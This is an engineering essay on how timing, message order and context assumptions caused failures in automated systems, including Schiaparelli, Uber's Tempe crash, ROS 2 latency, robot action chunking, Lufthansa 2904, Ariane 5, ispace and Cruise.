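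The software's estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, which implies a rotation rate of roughly 165 degrees per second if the flag lasted one second. At that rate, a flag lasting 15 milliseconds would have caused an error of only 2.5 degrees. The lander was actually swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second, so its rotation reversed every 0.2 seconds and most of the movement cancelled out, but the software had added up a full second of rotation in one direction.

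| Time (UTC) | What the lander did | What the software calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | Opened its parachute | Correct orientation |
| About 1 s later | Swung rapidly, then steadied | Orientation wrong by about 165° |
| 14:46:03 | Dropped its front heat shield | Same error |
| 14:46:19 | Switched on its radar | Negative altitude from correct radar distances |
| 14:46:46 | Continued down under the parachute | Radar accepted after a timeout |
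| 14:46:49 | Released the parachute and back shell | Altitude low enough for release |
| 14:46:51 | Started its thrusters | Altitude still negative |
| 14:46:54 | Stopped its thrusters at about 3.7 km | Energy low enough for shutdown |
| 14:47:28 | Hit the ground at about 150 m/s | |

The software calculated a negative altitude because it multiplied the radar's distance to the ground, measured along the lander's axis, by the cosine of the estimated tilt. Any estimated tilt above 90 degrees gives a negative height. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a true height of 3.7 kilometres became about −3.6 kilometres. At 165 degrees per second, the error would exceed 90 degrees after about 0.55 seconds.

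A consistency check detected the disagreement between the radar and the rest of the navigation system. But after the check had failed for more than five seconds, a timeout made the system use the radar anyway, because the lander couldn't land without it. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from the radar. They had not allowed for a wrong orientation estimate, although an upside-down lander could not have received radar echoes from the ground.

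The thrusters stopped when the lander's combined potential and kinetic energy fell below a limit. With a height of −3.6 kilometres, the calculated potential energy was so negative that speed hardly mattered. ESA's summary, *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, says that the thrusters fired for three seconds instead of 30 and the lander switched on its ground systems as if it had landed.

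The specification should have required the saturation flag to clear within 15 milliseconds of the rotation returning to the sensor's range. The engineers believed it would, but they hadn't recorded the flag's duration when they accepted the sensor from its supplier, and nobody tested the sensor's behaviour at saturation afterwards.

This condition was easier to foresee than the one on the Airbus. A bench test could have measured the flag. Simulations before the flight had produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second, and NASA's experience with supersonic parachutes suggested that violent swinging was likely. Tolker-Nielsen reports that the project did not treat saturation as an event to guard against, because its parachute model predicted much gentler movement. The inquiry board thought the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds.

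The board also recommended checks that don't depend on the flag. For example, altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot fall from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. Once the software detects an impossible value, it needs something else to use. The board suggested working out the lander's tilt from the radar, which would have required a separate landing mode.

### Uber in Tempe and the history that disappeared

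On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted where she was going.

The software labeled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of continuing along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and started a new history.

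| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
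| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The woman was walking steadily across the road. The lane widths in the NTSB report suggest that she covered about nine metres in those 5.6 seconds, an average of 1.6 metres per second. A line through two of her positions a second apart would have pointed into the SUV's lane. But the software treated her as stationary each time it relabelled her, and when a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, it predicted that she would travel along the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, into the space she was about to enter, and the plan failed 0.3 seconds later.

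The software then began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, or until the human operator took over, it held back braking while it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. Uber had introduced this delay because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. Like other persistence checks, it reduces false alarms but delays the response to real danger, and here the delay took up one of the last 1.2 seconds.

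The rule also restricted braking after the one-second wait. The software declared an emergency only if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. If the danger remained after the wait, the software braked fully only if it could now avoid the collision within those same limits. A car must brake harder the closer it gets to an obstacle that stays in its way, so full braking was possible only if the obstacle moved or the software revised its estimate. Otherwise, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, as it did 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman.

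The limits would have been adequate if the prediction had come earlier. The recorded speeds put the SUV about 48 metres away at 2.5 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either limit. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer stop within them. Even without the suppression, braking at those limits would then have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h, because the braking would have built up so slowly. After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With that change and the old braking limit, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. These figures are for braking that begins immediately, with no delay in the brakes themselves.

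Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the suppression began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before impact. She began steering 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman.

The missing timing condition has two parts. The software must keep using an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and any wait before braking must end while braking can still prevent or soften a collision.

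Uber could have known both parts beforehand. It's well known that people cross roads away from crosswalks, and the city had put up four signs near the site telling them not to. Yet according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design made no provision for jaywalking pedestrians. Uber had chosen the one-second suppression deliberately, so its engineers could have compared it with the time available at 70 km/h. It's harder to say whether they knew how often labels changed on the road, although the test cars recorded the data needed to find out.

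Uber later removed the suppression and made the software keep earlier positions across label changes. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a new version, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and because the new version contained other changes, the result doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). The original system had driven at up to 45 mph, where false alarms could have been more frequent or more dangerous.

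### When labels change but the object does not

The false signals on the Airbus and Schiaparelli were numbers that engineers could compare with physical limits. In Tempe, hand-written rules used a classifier's labels to decide whether to keep an object's history and where the object was likely to go. The label changed at least seven times in 4.4 seconds. Developers usually train such classifiers on examples, and a classifier can do well on separate images while changing its answer from one moment to the next. A test that only counts correct labels would not show how those changes affect the rules.

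A persistence check on the label would have done little to help here. If the software had accepted only labels that lasted a full second, it would have accepted "other" 4.2 seconds before impact and "bicycle" at 1.6 seconds. It would have treated the woman as stationary for most of the time between, and it would never have labeled her a "pedestrian". A shorter check would have let more of the label changes through.

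A requirement about movement would have been more useful than one about labels. It could require the software to keep an object's measured speed and direction when its label changes, as long as the sensors are still following it. Engineers could test this by replaying recorded drives with the labels changed and checking that the predicted paths stay close to the measured movement. They would also have to test the goals attached to each label, because the software predicted that the woman would travel along the left lane even after it had begun to build a new history for her.

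Keeping an object's history can also cause errors. If a cyclist comes out from behind a parked van and the software mistakes the two for one object, it applies the van's history to the cyclist, who may then appear to be standing still. In that case, resetting the history is correct. The specification therefore has to distinguish a new object from a new label for the same object, and state how much evidence the software needs before it discards earlier measurements.

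## Delay and message order between programs that run at the same time

Most robots and automated vehicles divide their work among several programs that run at the same time. One might read the camera, another find objects, and others plan a path and control the brakes. Each program can meet its specification while the vehicle still reacts to where an object was a third of a second ago, or carries out two commands in the wrong order. Delay and message order depend on how the programs' schedules interact, which a specification for a single program does not cover.

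### Messages, queues and callbacks

Many robots use the Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), software that carries messages between programs. A program, or node, publishes messages on a named channel called a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives a copy. The publisher's code doesn't depend on which nodes subscribe, so engineers can add or replace a node without changing the rest. Autoware, a framework for automated driving, runs on ROS 2. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest open-source framework of its kind.

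Each subscriber keeps arriving messages in a queue of limited length. The node handles them with a callback, a function it runs in response to a message or a timer. The callback takes the oldest message first, so a slow node with a long queue works on old data. Suppose a camera sends an image every 33 ms, and a detector with a queue of ten needs 40 ms to process each image. Once the queue is full, each new image pushes out the oldest, and the detector works on images that arrived about 0.3 seconds earlier. With a queue of one, it would always take the newest image.

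A queue that holds only one message can be dangerous for commands. If "stop" and "reverse" arrive in quick succession, "reverse" overwrites "stop". The right queue length depends on whether a message reports a state, which the next message replaces, or an event, which still matters after the next message arrives.

A scheduler called an executor decides which callback runs next. As Casini and colleagues explain, the standard executor in ROS 2 releases from 2020 to 2024 first collects the callbacks that are ready, at most one run of each, and then runs them one after another without interruption. Anything that becomes ready in the meantime waits for the next collection. Suppose one executor runs a brake controller on a 10 ms timer and an object detector that takes 80 ms. If both are ready at once, the brake controller runs for 2 ms and the detector for the next 80. The brake timer comes due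 eight times while the detector runs, but the executor runs the brake controller only once afterwards, so seven brake updates are lost even though no part has failed.

### Matching messages from different sensors

A program that combines camera images with scans from a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, has to match each image with the right scan. It can compare time stamps if each message keeps its original measurement time as it passes between programs. ROS 2 offers three matching rules. ExactTime accepts only identical stamps, and ApproximateTime groups messages whose stamps are close. LatestTime combines the newest message from each topic whenever any topic receives a new one, with no limit on how far apart the measurements are.

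The driving system in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) treated messages less than 100 ms apart as simultaneous. This tolerance is based on an assumption about how fast things in the environment move. A car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 metres in 100 ms. *The Matter of Time* (2021) illustrates that if the camera and lidar measure too far apart in time, the boxes that the software draws around the same object no longer overlap. The path planner may then get a wrong result.

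Matching also takes time, because a message has to wait for the others in its set to arrive. *Runtime Verification Containers for Publish/Subscribe Networks* (2024) describes a monitor for Autoware that used ApproximateTime to combine nine messages, some of which arrived only three times a second. Since ApproximateTime uses each message only once, the monitor could receive at most three complete sets a second, however fast the other sensors were.

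### How old the data can be

For a chain of programs that each run on their own timer, engineers can bound the data age, from the event in the world to the final command, with a simple sum. Let T be a program's period, and let R be its response time, the longest it can take from the moment it is due to run until it delivers its output. In the worst case, new data arrives just after the program has read its input. The program is next due within T, and it delivers its output within another R. Each program therefore adds at most T + R:

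data age ≤ (T₁ + R₁) + (T₂ + R₂) + … + (Tₙ + Rₙ)

Teper, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling*, use this bound for ROS 2. For a car with four such programs, the sum might look like this:

| Program | Period T | Response time R | T + R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 33 ms | 20 ms | 53 ms |
| Object detector | 100 ms | 80 ms | 180 ms |
| Path planner | 100 ms | 50 ms | 150 ms |
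| Brake controller | 10 ms | 2 ms | 12 ms |
| Total | 243 ms | 152 ms | 395 ms |

At 15 m/s, the car travels 5.9 metres in 395 ms. An engineer who tested each program separately and added up the response times would expect 152 ms, or 2.3 metres. The other 3.6 metres come from waiting between programs. If the programs start at random moments relative to one another, the average wait is half of each period. The average total delay at these response times is then about 274 ms.

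A camera that ran twice as fast would lower the bound by only about 17 ms. Running the planner whenever a new detection arrives, instead of on its own timer, would remove its 100 ms wait and lower the bound to 295 ms, or 4.4 metres.

Engineers measure the delay through a chain of programs in two ways. Maximum reaction time is the longest time from an event to the first response that takes it into account. Maximum data age is the longest time from a measurement to an action based on it. Günzel, Teper and colleagues (2023), in *On the Equivalence of Maximum Reaction Time and Maximum Data Age*, proved that the two are equal after start-up, once data has passed through the whole chain for the first time, so one calculation covers both.

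The bound also depends on each program running once in every period, and the standard ROS 2 executor can break that condition. If the brake controller and the detector share an executor, as in the earlier example, the controller can add 84 ms instead of 12 ms, which raises the total to about 470 ms. Teper and colleagues modified a newer executor so that every timer triggers a run in each period and an urgent callback waits for at most one less urgent callback.

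A program that finishes early can sometimes lengthen the delay of the whole chain, so running every program at its slowest does not reliably reveal the longest delay. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) aims to remove this effect. The bound still holds in such cases if R really is the longest response time.

### Twenty runs of the same software

Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, measured how much delay and message order vary. They ran the Autoware reference system 20 times for 60 seconds each and timed the path from the lidar to the vehicle's controls. This 24-node benchmark copies the structure of Autoware but replaces the real calculations with a fixed amount of arithmetic.

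After the first five seconds, the average delay ranged from 2.8 ms in one run to 87.4 ms in another. At 15 m/s, that difference amounts to 1.3 metres of travel. The lidar driver and the planner each ran on a 100 ms timer, and the offset between the timers depended on when each node finished starting up. Restarting the system could therefore change the average delay from 3 ms to 87 ms. During start-up, while the nodes were still connecting to one another, the longest delay was 1,455 ms.

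The order of messages changed too. The planner subscribed to six topics, which makes 15 pairs. For 12 of these pairs, the share of times one message came before the other differed by more than ten percentage points between runs. For three pairs, the usual order reversed completely from one run to another. So the planner could base its plan on different information each time, even though the workload was the same. The experiment shows that order and delay vary, but because the calculations were artificial, it does not show how often this would make a real car plan a bad path.

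### Gear and speed in the wrong order

Bateni, Lohstroh and colleagues (2022), in *Xronos*, examined the consequences in Autoware.Auto 1.0, a version of Autoware that could park a car by itself. Its vehicle interface publishes the gear on one topic and the speed on another. ROS 2 kept the order of messages within each topic, but not between the two. In the test, the interface sent four messages:

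1. The gear is "drive".
2. The speed is positive.
3. The gear is "reverse".
4. The speed is negative.

Sometimes the planner received the fourth message before the third, so its data described a car moving backwards in a forward gear.

Bateni and colleagues ran each test 300,000 times on a desktop computer with a simulated vehicle. Without unusual load, a check for this contradictory state passed 99.8 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, there is about an 82 per cent chance that 100 runs will show none. When messages came less than a millisecond apart, the error rate rose about a hundredfold and some messages disappeared.

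The planner's programmer has no good way to handle a negative speed in a forward gear. Treating it as a fault causes false alarms, but ignoring it means missing cases where the car really is rolling backwards down a slope.

A similar problem arises when one program's data is always newer than another's. In the same software, the planner took 75 ms on average to compute a path, while new speed readings came 30 times a second, so the steering and speed controller always had speed readings newer than the path it was following. Software can correct for this when a quantity changes gradually, as speed does, but it can't estimate a halfway point between "drive" and "reverse".

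The designers of Autoware.Auto foresaw one such danger. The planner could send "stop" through the controller and "reverse" directly to the vehicle interface, so "reverse" could arrive first. To prevent this, the designers added rules that made the interface finish all pending movement commands before it changed gear. Bateni and colleagues think such rules clutter the program and invite errors. The experiments showed messages out of order in a simulation but did not produce a collision.

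Like ROS 2, the AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform, a software standard for cars, does not specify the order in which a component processes incoming messages, according to *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (2019).

Collections of reported bugs give less direct evidence about timing faults. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) sorted faults in how ROS programs interact with one another, with hardware and with their surroundings. It traced 19 per cent of them to developers connecting nodes or interfaces incorrectly, and found 22 common repair patterns that covered 60 per cent of the bugs. These figures include interaction faults that don't involve timing. Such collections probably undercount timing faults, because developers can only report bugs they notice, and one that appears in two runs out of a thousand is easy to mistake for a glitch.

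### The aircraft door

*Deterministic Coordination across Multiple Timelines* (Lohstroh, Bateni and colleagues, 2024) uses an airliner's door to show how a small change can make message order unpredictable. Opening the door inflates its emergency slide if the slide is armed, so at the gate the crew must disarm the slide before opening the door. Suppose a manufacturer automates this with a program in the door that accepts two commands, "disarm the slide" and "open the door". If the cockpit sends both over the same reliable connection, they arrive in the order they were sent.

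Now the engineers add a program between the cockpit and the door. It passes on the disarm command only after sensors confirm that a boarding ramp is in place. The open command still goes directly to the door, so it can arrive before the disarm command. If it does, the slide inflates against the ramp. The cockpit and door programs haven't changed, and the new program meets its specification. But the original design relied on an unwritten assumption that both commands would take the same route.

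Giving the disarm command a higher priority would make the wrong order rarer but still possible. Lohstroh and colleagues point out that the fault would then also be less likely to appear in testing.

Their remedy is to order commands by logical time, which the programs attach to messages as time stamps, instead of by arrival:

1. The cockpit program gives both commands the same time stamp, taken from its clock.
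2. The ramp program keeps that stamp when it passes on the disarm command.
3. When the open command arrives, the door waits until its own clock is a set amount past the stamp. By then, any command with the same or an earlier stamp should have arrived.
4. The door handles commands in the order of their stamps. If two stamps are equal, it follows an order written into the program, with "disarm" first.

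The waiting time depends on how long messages and calculations can take and how much the clocks can differ. Suppose each network link takes up to 20 ms, the clocks at its two ends differ by up to 1 ms, and the ramp check takes up to 200 ms. The disarm command crosses two links, so the door must wait 2 × (20 + 1) + 200 = 242 ms after the stamp.

Lingua Franca, a programming language for coordinating separate programs, applies these rules automatically. It aims for deterministic execution, meaning that the same inputs with the same time stamps always produce the same sequence of actions. The sequence can still be wrong. If a programmer puts "open" before "disarm", the slide inflates whenever the two commands have the same stamp, but the first test will reveal the mistake.

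### What a fixed order costs

A quarter-second delay is acceptable for a door but may not be for a braking system. In *Maxwait*, Paladino, Li and Lee (2026) let engineers set the longest wait for each program. They let the door wait indefinitely, because they think a stuck door is better than one that opens without an answer from the ramp camera. That is sensible at the gate, but in an evacuation, a door that waits for a broken camera could trap the passengers, so the system also needs a way to detect the failure quickly. For this, Paladino and colleagues propose a deadline for detecting such failures rather than for opening the door.

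A second example is an emergency braking system with a lidar that reports every 50 ms and a radar that reports every 100 ms. When both reports are due, the controller waits up to 50 ms so it can compare them and avoid braking for a false alarm. When only the lidar report is due, it doesn't wait. The brakes also have a deadline of 50 ms. Unless the design allows extra time between controller and brakes, a full wait for a late sensor uses up the whole deadline. No setting avoids this conflict, because a system with slow messages must either respond later or act on incomplete information.

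If a message takes longer than the assumed limit, Lingua Franca detects that it is late and runs separate code that the engineers must write. They can avoid assuming a limit by using a central coordinator, which lets each program proceed only when no earlier message can still arrive. However, the coordinator can slow the whole system, and everything stops if it fails.

Bateni and colleagues moved Autoware.Auto to Lingua Franca and tested it with and without a central coordinator. With the coordinator, 300,000 test runs produced no ordering errors, but the delay from sensor to vehicle command rose substantially. Without it, waiting 5 ms was enough to prevent errors if messages came at least 1 ms apart, and the added delay was much smaller. For messages 0.1 ms apart or closer, the wait had to be several seconds, although such rates are unrealistic for this software.

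In the Autoware reference system, Teper and colleagues obtained the same message order in all 20 runs with Lingua Franca, and the average delay stayed between 100.8 and 100.9 ms. That is longer than the average in any ordinary ROS 2 run after start-up, though the longest delays were about the same, near 102 ms. With Lingua Franca, the lidar and planner timers always fired together, so each lidar scan arrived just too late for one planner run and waited for the next. Lingua Franca lets engineers set the offset between timers, and starting the planner a few milliseconds after the lidar should shorten the delay in every run.

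In a smaller experiment, two messages reached a node by separate paths, each with a random processing time of up to 10 ms. One particular message came first 49 per cent of the time under ordinary ROS 2 and every time under Lingua Franca. Adding a planned delay of 25 ms raised the typical total delay from about 10 ms to 27 ms, but reduced its standard deviation from 2.4 ms to less than 0.1 ms.

Teper and colleagues built a tool that converts existing ROS 2 programs without changing their code. It rejects systems in which several nodes publish on the same topic, a callback stops to wait for an answer, or nodes join or leave while the system is running. Engineers would have to redesign such systems before converting them. Edward Lee, one of Lingua Franca's developers, is an author of all these studies, so tests by an independent group would strengthen the evidence.

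### Learned controllers that plan in blocks

Delay is harder to avoid when the controller is a large neural network. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words, such as "fold the towel", and produces movements for a robot. Running the model usually takes longer than one step of the robot's control loop, so the model computes a block of future movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out part of each chunk before switching to a new one.

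*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) describes the timing with three numbers. The prediction horizon H is the number of actions in a chunk. The execution horizon s is the number of steps between the starts of consecutive calculations. The inference delay d is the number of steps each calculation takes. For example, a robot might have 20 ms steps, with H = 50 and s = 25. If the model takes 100 ms to calculate a chunk, d is 5.

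The simplest arrangement is to stop the robot while the model runs. In this example, it would pause for 100 ms after every half-second of movement. There would be no need to pause if the model finished within a single step, but *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls this practically unattainable. The alternative is to compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the old one. But by the time the new chunk is ready, its first five actions are out of date. If the robot skips them, it may jerk, for instance if the old chunk was moving the arm to the left of a cup and the new one moves it to the right.

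Real-time chunking, from Black and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, makes the new chunk continue from the old one:

1. At every control step, the robot takes the next action from the current chunk and stores the latest camera images and other sensor readings.
2. After a minimum number of steps, a background process starts to compute a new chunk from the latest readings.
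3. The process estimates d cautiously from a record of recent delays.
4. It fixes the first d actions of the new chunk to match the old actions that the robot will carry out in the meantime.
5. The model fills in the remaining actions to fit. It starts with random numbers and turns them into movements over several passes. During each pass, the algorithm also pulls later actions towards the old chunk where the two overlap, but less strongly.
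6. When the calculation ends, the robot switches to the new chunk at the current step, and the process records the actual delay.

In the example, the first five actions of the new chunk are fixed, the next 20 overlap with the old chunk and can change somewhat, and the last 25 are new. If the calculation takes eight steps instead of the expected five, the robot carries out three more old actions than the new chunk allowed for. Pulling the overlapping actions toward the old chunk makes a jump less likely but doesn't rule one out.

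A robot can move smoothly while acting on old information. It starts using a chunk d steps after receiving the images the chunk is based on, and stops using it s + d steps after receiving them. In the example, the robot therefore acts on images between 100 and 600 ms old. An object on a conveyor belt moving at 0.3 m/s travels 18 centimetres in 600 ms. If the model starts a new calculation as soon as it finishes the last, s falls to 5 and the oldest images in use are 200 ms old, which reduces the distance to 6 centimetres. These figures leave out the time the camera takes to capture and send an image, which would add to the images' age.

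Newer methods mainly change how the model joins the chunks. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* trains the model to continue from a given set of first actions, so the algorithm doesn't have to correct every pass while the robot is working. It uses only the d fixed actions from the overlap, which may leave less protection if the delay estimate is too low. *CT-VAM* (2026) keeps the overlapping actions on the same path from random numbers to finished movements during every pass that the model followed in training. Forcing them to their final values can give the model inputs unlike any in its training data.

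With the method in *CT-VAM*, the robot waits only for its first chunk, and later calculations run entirely while it is moving. This removes the pauses, but each chunk still depends on images from before its calculation began. A test that measures only how quickly the robot finishes a task could miss the risk from old images. The specification needs a separate limit on the age of the images used for each movement, based on how fast the surroundings can change. A robot folding towels alone could safely use images 600 ms old, but one that hands tools to a person may need much newer ones.

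## The same signal in a different situation

A reading can be accurate, recent and in the right order and still lead to a dangerous command, because the machine is in a situation its designers didn't anticipate. Accident reports document three ways this context gap arises. A proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for something the controller can't measure, can stop tracking it. Engineers can reuse a design in conditions that its original designers never considered. And a fallback response, which a machine carries out when something seems to have gone wrong, can start in circumstances where it does harm.

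### Lufthansa 2904 and the weight on the wheels

After landing, an airliner slows down with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift. Spoilers and reversers can be disastrous in the air, so the Airbus A320 unlocks them only on the ground. No sensor measures "on the ground" directly. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the rules that stood in for it:

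- The spoilers extend if the shock-absorbing struts of both main landing gears carry at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both sides turn faster than 72 knots (133 km/h).
- The reversers deploy only if both struts are compressed.
- The wheel brakes work once the wheels on both sides turn fast enough.

The rules assume that a landed aircraft presses down on both main gears or spins up its wheels. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with 70 people on board. The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes and had added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The extra speed kept more of the aircraft's weight on the wings. The crew also banked right against a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first. The tyres probably slid on a film of water from the start, which would have kept the wheels from spinning up.

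| Time after right wheels touch | Distance along runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 770 m | 170 knots | Right strut compresses |
| 3 s | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose wheel touches |
| 4 s | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 s | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left strut compresses |
| 11 s | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully extended |
| 14 s | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
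| 31 s | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway and caught fire. One of the pilots and one passenger died.

To register a landing by weight, the software needed a combined load of 12.6 tonnes on the two struts, about a fifth of the aircraft's weight of about 58.9 tonnes, split almost equally between them. Spoilers are meant to take weight off the wings, but the software withheld them until that weight had already shifted. The alternative test, wheel speed, was no real backup, because a tyre too lightly loaded to compress its strut also slides more easily on water.

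During the nine-second delay, the aircraft travelled 755 metres along the runway and lost only 16 knots. From the moment the left strut compressed, it slowed by an average of about 1.95 m/s² until the runway ended. If it had slowed at that rate from the first touch, it would have stopped after about 2,730 metres, with 70 metres to spare. That margin is too small to show that the delay alone caused the accident. The Warsaw commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and the braking logic as a factor that affected their actions. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, against a limit of 10, and the crew could still have climbed away and tried again. Once they had committed to landing, they could not override the lock.

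### Ariane 5 and the software from a slower rocket

The first Ariane 5 broke up on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after its main engine received the command to ignite. For guidance, it relied on two identical units, one active and one spare, that measured its movement and calculated its orientation and speed. Their software was almost the same as on Ariane 4, an earlier rocket that picked up horizontal speed a fifth as fast.

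The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a function that aligned the units before launch. It worked out which way was down and which way was north, on the assumption that the rocket was standing still. On Ariane 4, the function ran for about 40 seconds into the flight. This let controllers halt the countdown in its last seconds and restart it without a new alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets' software would stay alike. The failure then unfolded in five steps:

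1. The alignment function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which rose with the rocket's horizontal speed.
2. The program tried to convert this value into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion failed.
3. The specification required a unit to report any such error, save the details and shut down its processor. The spare unit did this first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later.
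4. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read it as flight data.
5. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, and the air tore it apart.

The units had measured the speed correctly. Engineers had looked for conversions that might fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent and thought the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal bias, that was true on Ariane 4. A hypothetical value that peaks at 10,000 on the slower rocket has a threefold margin, but at five times the speed it would reach 50,000 if it grew in proportion.

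Nobody checked the margin against the new rocket's planned flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so the supplier had no reason to test with it. Simulations of the whole flight could have exposed the error, but they used a software model in place of the real units. After the accident, engineers ran the real software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The project already had the trajectory before the launch, so it could have tested for this condition then.

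The shutdown rule also depended on an assumption that a healthy spare could take over. It came from a tradition of guarding against random hardware faults, but here both units ran the same program, so the same software fault could stop both. The Inquiry Board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal".

### ispace and the crater rim

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander on 26 April 2023 after the software rejected a correct measurement. The lander estimated its altitude and compared the estimate with readings from a sensor. If the two differed by too much, a filter treated the sensor as faulty and blocked its readings from then on. The filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the sensor broke.

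On the way to the landing site, the lander flew over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about three kilometres. Its measured altitude rose by the same amount, and the filter rejected the sensor's readings. The newsletter Moon Monday identifies the sensor as a laser rangefinder and the crater as Atlas. ispace (2023) reported that the lander's estimated altitude reached zero when it was still about five kilometres up. By then it had slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned for touchdown, and it kept descending at that speed. The remaining descent would have taken 83 minutes at 1 m/s, but the fuel ran out first, and the lander is thought to have fallen freely to the surface.

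ispace calls a change of landing site a major contributing factor. The company made the change after the critical design review, which it had completed in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route. This explains why nobody saw the filter fail in a simulation. It explains less well why the filter had no rule for steep ground, which is common on the Moon.

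Schiaparelli's software had the opposite rule and accepted its radar after a timeout. In both landers, the designers had decided in advance which of two conflicting sources to trust. The ispace filter could instead have checked whether the new readings agreed with one another. After the jump at the rim, the readings should have kept changing smoothly, whereas a broken sensor often freezes or gives erratic readings. But a sensor with a constant error of three kilometres would also pass that check.

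### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped on top of her, and then started moving again to pull over.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), after a collision the car's software would either pull over out of traffic or keep the car where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape along the side, when nobody is in front of the car or beneath it, because it clears the lane and lowers the risk of a second crash.

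The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for the company, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version with California's utilities regulator. The car hit the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and stopped 1.78 seconds later. The software had an inaccurate position for her and classed the collision as a side impact, which required the car to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not detect this because an edge on its map was mislabelled. The car moved off one-twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

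This case is less clear-cut than the others because the position estimate was wrong, but the software also underused other readings that were accurate. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not track them or identify them as part of a person. Her body also held back the car, making one rear wheel turn at a different speed from the others. The software interpreted this as a fault in the car's ability to move and stopped it. Stopping was the right response, but only by luck, because the rule did not cover trapped people. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

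Cruise's software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian when it chose its response, so the changing labels that misled Uber's software in Tempe played no part after this collision. The history of the scene would still have helped. The car had tracked the woman until shortly after the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before its own impact, and then lost her. Koopman argues that a pedestrian who disappears a few feet away, just after a collision, is probably still close by.

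Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The sequence with the Nissan was hard to foresee, but engineers didn't need to foresee it to write the missing condition. Any car that runs someone over may have that person underneath it, so they could have specified beforehand that the car must not move after hitting a person until it has located that person.

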